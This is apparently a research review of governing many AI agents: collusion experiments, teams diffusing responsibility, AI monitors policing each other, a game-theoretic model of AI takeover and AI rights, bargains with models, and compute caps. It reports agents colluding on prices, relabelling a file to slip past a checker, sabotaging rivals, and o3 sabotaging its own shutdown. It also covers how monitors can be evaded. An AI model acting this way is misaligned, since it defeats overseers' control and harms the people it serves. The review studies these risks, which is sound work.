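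In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on price collusion. Two AI agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of both products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not send each other messages, but both could see past prices and quantities. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

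The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings. They ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. In the first, firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, an ordinary program acted as an automatic regulator, monitoring output and market shares. It first issued a warning, then fined firms 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profits, and it could suspend a firm that continued. Firms that went back to competing could earn relief from their fines.

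| Rules | Simulations with severe collusion | Simulations with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% |
| Written ban | 44% | 69% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 6% | 24% |

The written ban made little difference, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, they colluded more with the ban than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The programme relies on the same condition for deterrence as Becker's theory of crime.

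The regulator's existence alone did not deter collusion, since it took action in 81 of the 90 simulations and imposed 427 fines in total. The first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, which is soon enough for price-fixing but too late to prevent an act that does irreversible harm. The regulator punished much the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the results can't rule out that firms would learn to collude in ways that neither the regulator nor the researchers would detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and they want tests with three or more firms and with open communication.

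Written rules did much better in Abdullah X (2026), *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. An AI planner at one organisation held a confidential file and had to find a specialist to work on it. An outside specialist offered the highest reward, but the planner could send the file out only with approval or, in some cases, after properly removing the sensitive material. The main experiment tested each set of rules 384 times, using four models.

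With no rule, 12% of runs ended in a transfer that the policy would have forbidden. A brief written rule reduced this to 7%. A detailed rule, which explained that changing the file's form did not lift the restriction, reduced it to zero. A program that checked every action against the file's original restriction also allowed no violations, but it had to block attempts in 51 runs. In 44 of those, the planner then completed the task properly.

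A cruder program checked only the file's current label and let through 22 violations. In one, the planner relabelled the file, which made the transfer appear permissible, and then sent it out. An enforcer therefore needs a record of permissions that agents can't change, just as an auditor needs accounts that the cashier can't edit.

The rule about the file was probably easier to follow than the ban on collusion. It forbade a specific act, and asking for approval still earned nine-tenths of the highest reward. The firms had to judge when ordinary caution became collusion, and they had no approved way to earn the same profit. The file experiment is also weak evidence about groups, since a single planner made all the decisions in the main study. A reasonable reading of the two experiments is that clear instructions can prevent many violations, but sanctions or hard blocks are needed where the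 rule is vague or breaking it brings a large gain.

### Responsibility within a team

Agents can also cause harm without intending to break any rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

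The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, because nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the patients with sepsis and nobody without it would cost $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 and would miss half the cases.

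Teams put much less weight on saving lives than a single agent did, though the gap varied by model. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer evidently can't predict how a team will behave from how one copy behaves, or from how the same team did on another task.

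Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Programmers in a team concentrated on their own part of the code and were less likely to test the finished program. When they did discover that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

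Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including group chats and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements. Together these generally brought the teams' behaviour close to a single agent's, though they only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task. A similar arrangement worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients.

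All five models came from Anthropic, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged from transcripts what each agent had tested or ignored. The experiment took the single agent's choice as its standard. A hospital with a fixed budget might have preferred the team's choice, but it would still want somebody to make that choice deliberately.

The agents in those teams had a common project. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that worked for different people and shared a limited resource. They compared one agent that served everybody with a team that had a separate agent for each person. The comparison used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

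In one setting, four to sixteen researchers had to share a budget for running AI jobs overnight. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent shared by all the researchers scored 64%, separate agents that could talk to each other scored 30%, and separate agents that couldn't talk scored 7%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

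The shared agent also did better at merging code before a deadline and at handling group orders and bookings. In a fully booked clinic, where agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced, Opus 5 agents that could read shared notes about patients but couldn't message each other did better than those that could message, by 81% to 70%.

Remedies worked when they addressed the particular cause of failure. Adding a team lead helped the researchers' agents at every team size, and a lead told to put the most valuable jobs first beat the single shared agent in teams of four and eight. But putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped with group orders, because the agent that placed the order often hadn't yet received the relevant message. With that change, Opus 5 honoured the key request in 47% of previously failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers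 simply ran them again. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

One AI system shouldn't necessarily run everything, because a single shared agent concentrates control, and if it has bad motives, it already holds everyone's resources. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that agents belonging to different people may have no lead when they meet by chance. Nobody in such a group has the authority to appoint one.

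### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg draws on research into human institutions to propose seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents. The principles cover how agents should contribute, judge and take direction, and Törnberg presents them as hypotheses to test. The experiments on markets and teams are relevant to some of these principles but were not designed to test them.

| Principle | What it would require | Closest experimental evidence |
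|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Agents that benefit from a shared resource also help to maintain it | No direct test; Paliskara and colleagues found that many agents in large teams did nothing |
| Accountable authority | Decision-makers have to justify decisions, and others can appeal | Partly tested: naming a lead often helped, but nobody tested appeals |
| Separate functions | Different agents do jobs whose incentives conflict, such as producing work and judging it | Partly tested: separate reviewers did not reliably make teams safer |
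| Independent viewpoints | Judgements come from different models and operators | Partly tested: pairing different models did not reduce market collusion |
| Criticism and correction | Others can challenge decisions, and errors lead to changes | Partly tested: mutual review was unreliable |
| Human direction | People set goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose methods | No test that varied how much authority people had |
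| Learning and adaptation | People revise the rules as they see the effects | No test of continuing revision |

Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents, which applies the first five principles. To publish there, agents have to earn credits by reviewing other work. The paper describes the journal's rules but reports no results from it. Each principle can also fail. For example, Törnberg notes that credits for reviewing could lead to superficial reviews or to agents agreeing to approve each other's papers.

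The case for independent viewpoints is stronger than the market result suggests, because groups of agents often suppress the information that matters most. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the shared facts favoured the wrong option and each agent's private facts pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Independent viewpoints help only if agents disclose what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

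Few such institutions exist. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a system for running autonomous agents on the open internet, and found at most 19% of the 64 institutional functions on a checklist drawn from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs. A checklist based on another theory would give a different percentage, but the result fits Anthropic's observation that agents don't yet have equivalents of courts and reputation.

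### AI agents policing one another

Other AI agents could check the work of 100,000 fast copies if people can't. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to favour selfish AI systems. One remedy he discusses is an "AI Leviathan", named after Hobbes's book, in which a group of AI agents jointly restrains any agent that threatens the others or humanity. The group would have to be stronger than any offender, but no single member would, and its members could work as fast as the agents they watched.

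A Leviathan of this kind needs most of its members to want the rules enforced. Hart could assume this of people because people differ, so a plot usually attracts only some of them. If the agents are all copies of one model, whatever turns one of them against the rules may also turn the copies that enforce the rules.

Human organisations rely heavily on tips from employees, but we can't assume that AI agents will supply such tips about their colleagues without training and a channel for doing so. Roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the swarm. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would have been about 0.09%. Perhaps the agents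 had no obvious way to report it.

Agents may also collude with the agents they are supposed to watch. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in charge of competing shops, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. They still colluded without any direct communication, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Cutting off messages between a monitor and its target would therefore not be enough to prevent collusion if both did better when the monitor didn't report the target.

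Using a different company's model as the monitor should help with shared blind spots, but it would not by itself remove a shared interest. In the market experiment, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. But both firms in that experiment profited from collusion. Overseers could give a monitor different incentives by rewarding it for reporting violations and ensuring that it gains nothing from the work it reviews. Competition authorities similarly offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

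Overseers can test monitors by planting violations. A monitor that deliberately ignored one violation in ten would pass thirty such tests only about 4% of the time, if it couldn't tell the planted cases from real ones. Overseers could also detect favouritism by comparing how often a monitor reports copies of itself with how often it reports unrelated models.

Overzealous enforcement is also a danger. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* warns of costly enforcement and cascades of punishment. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some locked their rivals out of the computer or planted malicious code disguised as a rival's. Agents with police powers could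 make the same mistake about an innocent agent, and they would have more authority to act on it.

Newer models handled this better, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those, the agents held a contest to decide which language was fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. This was a sensible way to end a fight, but it meant that the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to obey. An AI police force that settled disputes this way might keep order without being under human control.

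Milder forms of mutual policing would give agents less power over each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents report breaches they see. Once somebody has verified a breach, everyone who deals with the offender would restrict what it may do until it has put things right. The proposal is based on the example of a band of hunters in which even low-ranking members could shun a successful hunter who had cheated. Restricting permissions should work on an agent whatever its motives, if every important counterparty takes part. It is unknown whether disapproval from other agents would also change how it behaves later.

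An AI force strong enough to restrain every other agent might also be able to restrain people. This is Feaver's dilemma about armies again, except that human soldiers can individually refuse an order, while copies of a model may all make the same decision. Governments could divide the force among unrelated models and give none of them control over the computers the others run on. People would also need to keep the power to suspend any part of the force, and enough working alternatives to manage without that part.

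## Law and bargains that give AI systems a reason to comply

A fine deters an agent only if the agent has something to lose, and a threat to shut it down works only if good behaviour would have kept it running. The law currently treats AI systems as software, so their owners can delete or retrain them at any time, however well they have behaved. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, proposes protecting humans by giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The argument requires AI systems to pursue goals and respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

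### Why both sides attack

Suppose a company owns an AI system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%. A replacement with an 80% overlap would be much more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to shut the system down or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the government will probably help the company. The system therefore has a reason to see people in general as a threat.

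Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AI. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
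| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

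The numbers are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than defending, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, such as one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model therefore shows how war could be rational, but it isn't much evidence that war is likely. If a human-level system is in a good sandbox, most attacks will fail, so 5,000 is far too high a value for attempting one.

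More punishment would not help in this game, because the AI already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000, humans could make the AI work for them while treating it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if the attack yields only 3,999, no such division is possible, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. Humans would also lose something whenever they honoured this right, so the AI might doubt that they would keep honouring it.

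### How contracts change the game

Both sides gain from trade, which makes a promise to continue trading easier to believe. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without an enforceable contract, each side would do best by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back, so neither would make the deal. If a court can make whoever breaks the contract pay damages, both do best by keeping their word, and in the model each gains 3 units per trade.

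Courts can enforce small contracts between humans and AI, but a peace treaty can't solve the problem because a successful takeover would leave no court to enforce it. The two sides can also make small contracts repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful one-sided attack.

This calculation gives a distant gain the same weight as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth d times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. So if the AI expects more than a 0.06% chance of shutdown between one trade and the next, attacking is worth more to it than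 trading forever. With one trade a day, this is about a 20% chance of shutdown per year. A model that expects its developer to replace it within a year would therefore gain more by attacking, unless the deal also protected it after its replacement.

If both sides know when trading will end, each has a reason to attack before then. On the last day, an attack is worth more than one final trade, and both sides can foresee this. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on neither side knowing the end date.

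Even with a long future of trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The AI's best choice depends on how much it trusts humans. If future trade is worth 6,000 to it, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. That limit rises to 83% if trade is worth 10,000 and falls to about 0.1% if trade is worth 5,001.

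For this reason Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights before AI is dangerous. People would be giving up work they could have taken for nothing, which would make it believable that they meant to cooperate.

The evidence cited to show that trade prevents violence comes from humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the people involved were roughly equal and couldn't copy themselves. Whether AI systems would respond the same way is still theoretical.

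### Relative power and gains from trade

The argument applies to AI of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein describe as roughly human-level, with wide margins above and below. People can reliably control a weaker system without offering it anything, and a much stronger one could take what it wanted. Between those extremes, people and AI systems both have something to lose by fighting.

In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from war and should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% from war and humans would expect 8%. Peace would still be better for both, but humans would have little bargaining power, and the AI could demand at least 72% of everything.

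Humans who foresaw a shift in power toward AI would have a reason to attack while they were still ahead. Historians have explained some wars between declining and rising powers this way. Capping AI's abilities would reduce the danger by slowing the shift, though the balance could still change as companies ran more copies of the AI.

The argument also requires that people continue to have something to sell. They might, even if AI were better at every job, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour would give up $500 of legal work to do it, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system with very valuable uses for its computing power might pay people to maintain its servers.

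Comparative advantage protects people only if they don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need advanced AI chips to stay alive, so a system short of chips could gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, so a system short of energy might do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. A capability ceiling would make trade more secure, because people would probably remain better than AI at some valuable tasks.

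Salib and Goldstein think these incentives would survive large increases in AI's power. They argue that an AI system would lose its reason to cooperate only if it could win a conflict with almost no losses or faced almost no limits on what it could do. This seems too optimistic, because the system only has to expect more from attacking than from trading. That could happen if it expected fairly small losses from winning and fairly small gains from trade.

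### Whether rights would help AI take power

The main objection to letting an AI system own property is that it could use that property to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Containment normally restricts a system's access to money, so a right to own property would directly weaken containment.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would rarely make things worse. A weak system would remain easy to control even with some money. A system that needed only a little money to become dangerous wasn't weak, because it might have got the money without rights, by persuading people or escaping. A system that could easily overpower humanity would be no more dangerous with rights than without them. For systems in between, their model predicts near-certain conflict without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

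They concede that a delay could be disastrous, because people might have had some chance of defeating the original system but would have none against the richer and more capable one it became. They would therefore make AI's rights conditional on duties. AI systems would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. They might have to record how they used computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how far a violation had helped a system become ungovernable, because the violation might not yet have done any harm.

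Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to reproduce freely, to improve themselves or to have comprehensive privacy, but they take no firm position on whether AI should vote. They also want people to strengthen their own position. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky for the AI. A system that crippled the production of advanced chips after a takeover would also make an attack risky, since it might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people.

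These replies are strong only if conflict is almost certain without rights. If containment alone can deter a human-level system, letting it own property might make a manageable system dangerous. If 100,000 agents each saved $10,000 in a year, together they would have $1 billion. Regulators might then struggle to tell a harmless investment from an attempt to gain influence.

Another difficulty is that people could withdraw AI's rights in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein expect this to happen after a frightening incident, and they present it as a reason not to worry about granting rights too early. But an AI system could expect it too, and the easier the rights are to cancel, the less reason the AI has to count on a future in which it can trade. Limited bargains over particular tasks therefore look like a better place to start with human-level systems that developers can still contain.

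### Paying a model to cooperate

A developer can offer such a bargain without a change in the law. It might promise computing time and an amnesty to a model that admits it has been working against its overseers. In the earlier example of the dishonest employee, a pay rise raised the chance of success she needed before she would steal, from 61% to 78%. Carlsmith identifies five difficulties in giving AI a similar incentive, and thinks the approach is most promising for systems that are not yet in a good position to seize power.

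One difficulty with bargains is that a system that could easily take over has little reason to accept a reward it could take for itself.

The developer may also not know what the model wants, especially if the model has been hiding its goals. In that case, the developer could offer something useful for almost any goal, such as computing time or some control over the model's future copies. It could also store the model and promise to reward it once researchers are better at identifying its motives. The developer could learn a lot from how the model uses the reward, for example if a model that had always claimed to want only to help users spent its computing time on something very strange.

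Some rewards could also help a rogue plan. Suppose the pay rise in the example were computing power for an AI system, and it raised the system's chance of a successful theft from 50% to 80%. That is above the new threshold of 78%, so the reward would cause the theft it was meant to prevent. Carlsmith points out that a reward has to improve the system's best honest option more than its best rogue one. Legal protections may pass this test even if every system gets them, because they would be worth little after a takeover had ended the legal order. A developer could also reward only cooperation it can verify, such as a report that another model has sabotaged some code.

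Credibility may be harder to achieve. Developers often give models false information in tests, and people have already made AI systems offers they didn't intend to honour. A model that had learned about this would be right to be suspicious. If it thought the employer in the example had only a 50% chance of paying, the threshold would rise to 69% instead of 78%. Carlsmith suggests that developers build a record of honesty, put their promises in public records that are hard to fake, and reserve one channel only for genuine offers. Developers can guarantee a reward inside their own laboratory next week much more easily than they can guarantee legal treatment in twenty years, when AI may have transformed the world.

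Finally, the reward may have to be very large. A goal that needs few resources is easy to satisfy, but a system whose goals can always be furthered with more resources may demand a large share of them all, and such systems have the strongest reasons to seek power. A group of rogue AI systems could also make a competing offer, forcing humans to offer more.

People have only begun to try offering bargains to AI systems. Carlsmith cites 2025 experiments by Greenblatt and Fish and by Finlinson and West, and describes Anthropic's decision to let Claude end conversations as an early way of improving a model's conditions. Nobody can yet be confident that an offer would change the behaviour of a model that had a real opportunity to escape.

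### Obeying the law without rights

As Salib and Goldstein summarise *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, developers would train AI systems to want to comply with the law. Such systems would not need to be paid to comply. They also would not need property or legal standing, so developers could keep them as tightly contained as before. Salib and Goldstein would add outside pressure by letting people sue AI systems, which could then lose money or freedom.

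Law-following AI is a kind of alignment, so developers can't yet confirm that the training has worked. It would probably work best where the law is specific, since AI agents in the earlier experiments followed a detailed rule about a confidential file much better than a general ban on collusion. Many laws are closer to the general ban, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which leaves an agent to judge what is reasonable. A court may decide only after somebody has been hurt.

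### Companies that AI agents run

Suing an AI system requires working out which system to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or whom it was working for.

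Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect each action to a responsible person, but they don't think this is enough. If a Walmart employee committed a murder and only Walmart could be punished, the law would do little to deter the employee, who was best placed to prevent it. Similarly, the owner of an AI system often can't foresee or watch everything it does. A penalty on the system itself can influence its behaviour only if the penalty affects something that matters to the system's goals.

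It isn't obvious what an AI system would want a bargain to protect. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. A promise to preserve one copy might therefore reassure some systems but not others.

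One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. Its owners have to identify themselves to a registry. The company can hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Its AI manager has a secure digital key and can give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Any action taken under the company's key legally counts as the company's, so a court doesn't have to decide how many agents were involved or whether they were copies of each other.

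If the company causes harm, a court can take its money. The manager needs that money to pay for computing power and pursue its goals, so it has a reason to obey the law and to share the key only with agents it trusts. A manager that chose those agents badly would waste the company's assets and eventually bankrupt it. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent goals, even if outsiders don't know which AI systems run them.

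Banks and websites already use similar digital credentials, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that software can govern. The rest of the system is still a proposal, and the prediction that badly run A-corps would fail and leave more responsible ones is untested. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the system voluntarily, so they would eventually require AI agents to use registered A-corps for public-facing actions and require businesses to check their credentials, much as banks have to check their customers' identities.

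Bankruptcy is a poor safeguard against rare but very large harms. Suppose an A-corp has $50,000 and takes a 1% risk of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the company expects to lose only $500, because it can't pay more than it has. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, with exceptions when owners have given a company too little capital or used it for fraud, and they would consider unlimited liability if this didn't work. Compulsory insurance would also help. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mostly for crime.

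An A-corp gives AI systems less independence than the rights Salib and Goldstein propose, because people still own the company. It will do little to reassure a system that fears shutdown if the owners can close the company or withdraw its money whenever they like. But the owners' power to do so also makes an A-corp safer to try.

### Where human law stops fitting

All of these arrangements rely on people to write and enforce the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects this to change as AI agents use legal institutions and increasingly help run them.

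AI agents can already do things that would be illegal if a person did them. In Kolt's example, a start-up founder tells three agents to research a market, develop a product and prepare a pitch to investors, then leaves them to work without supervision. The agents might breach a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead investors. They aren't legal persons, and it may be difficult to hold the founder responsible for their independent decisions. Laws in California and New York partly address this by covering the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

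Agents will also want to use contracts and courts for their own tasks. If 100,000 agents each made 50 contracts a day and sued over one in a thousand, they would file 5,000 lawsuits a day. Human judges would struggle to hear them all, so governments would be tempted to let AI decide the cases. AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges, though Kolt notes that using them this way is controversial.

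This creates a problem for law-following AI, because the systems would help shape the rules they were supposed to obey. A model that advised legislators, drafted contracts and decided disputes could gradually change what the law meant through many small choices. Kolt warns that legal rules could become more centralised, more brittle and easier for AI agents to reshape, although AI could also strengthen legal institutions by improving information and enforcement. Existing law was not designed for AI agents, and Kolt thinks humans and AI may eventually develop the law together.

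Kolt is mainly concerned with superintelligence, but the speed and number of AI agents would cause much of this trouble even if each had only human-level ability. Capping AI at that level would therefore not be enough to keep people in charge of the law. Legislatures could reserve some decisions for humans, including final appeals and any change to the legal powers of AI systems.

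## Keeping capability below a fixed ceiling

Containment, penalties and bargains all get weaker as AI becomes more capable than the people in charge of it, so these methods depend on keeping AI near human level. The most common proposal is a cap on training compute. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so regulators could look for the largest run that produces a model people can still control, and forbid anything larger.

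Regulators like compute caps mainly because they can check whether developers comply. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed. A developer would struggle to hide that many chips and their power supply.

No fixed number of operations corresponds to human-level ability. Regulators can only choose a limit by looking at existing models, and the right limit changes whenever somebody finds a better algorithm.

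### How fast a cap loosens

Suppose a law caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After five years, a developer who still legally trains at the same cap can achieve what would originally have taken 3⁵ = 243 times as much computation, or about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

To keep capability below a fixed ceiling, regulators have to lower the compute cap as fast as algorithms become more efficient. If the cap starts at C and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, it has to be C / gᵗ after t years. If efficiency triples each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall by two-thirds every year, to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years.

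The threefold rate is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers. They estimated that the computation needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

Progress now looks faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the best current estimate of how quickly a given ability gets cheaper, but it measures training efficiency only indirectly, because it counts the cost of running a model and includes savings from cheaper chips. It also includes improvements in post-training, which the older estimate left out. The right rate for a training cap is probably between the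 two estimates, so the table also includes a sixfold rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed cap permits after five years | Yearly cut needed to stand still | Time until eight H100s could reach the lowered cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times as much | 67% | 5.5 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times as much | 83% | 3.3 years |
| 13 times | about 371,000 times as much | 92% | 2.3 years |

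A cap that fell fast enough to hold AI's abilities constant would soon be too low for inspectors to enforce by looking for large data centres, because eight chips fit in one ordinary server.

Low caps may loosen more slowly than the table suggests, because many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, so developers under a low cap would gain little from it.

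Anthropic's 2026 models show how a fixed compute threshold can go out of date. California and New York impose extra safety duties on developers whose models reach 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

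Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in a post the same day. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Computation would still matter a great deal, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data, which a limit on single runs doesn't restrict.

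This is a serious problem for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that developers with unmonitored chips may already be able to train dangerous models, or may be able to soon. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that methods developers found in 2026 give about three times the effective compute. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, matching it with those methods would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A cluster that size is still hard to hide, but at the same rate of improvement, about 3,600 chips would be enough two years later.

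### Ways around a limit on training

A cap can also let through more capable models than intended, because developers can improve a model without a larger pretraining run. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Pretraining compute was therefore a reasonable guide to ability at the time. But if post-training takes only 1% of the total, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only roughly double the total. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, in which models practise on problems and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers.

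A rule could count compute from both pretraining and post-training, and McCandlish has clarified that the 10²⁶ FLOP figure includes both. But this still counts an operation in post-training the same as one in pretraining, though the former may add much more capability.

Developers can also use more computation when the model runs. If a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, it has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs and many software attacks. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress came from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning at the time of use.

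Falling costs make this leak larger. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The same money then bought about 750 times as many answers. A regulator could limit how much computation a model uses at once, but a business serving many customers can use as much as a single system working on one hard problem.

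Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student needs less computation to learn good answers than the teacher needed to find them. If the cap counts only the computation used to train the student, a developer could comply by using a teacher that predates the law or comes from a country without a cap. Regulators could add the teacher's computation to the student's total, but they would need to know which model was the teacher. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, so almost every new model has learned something from older ones.

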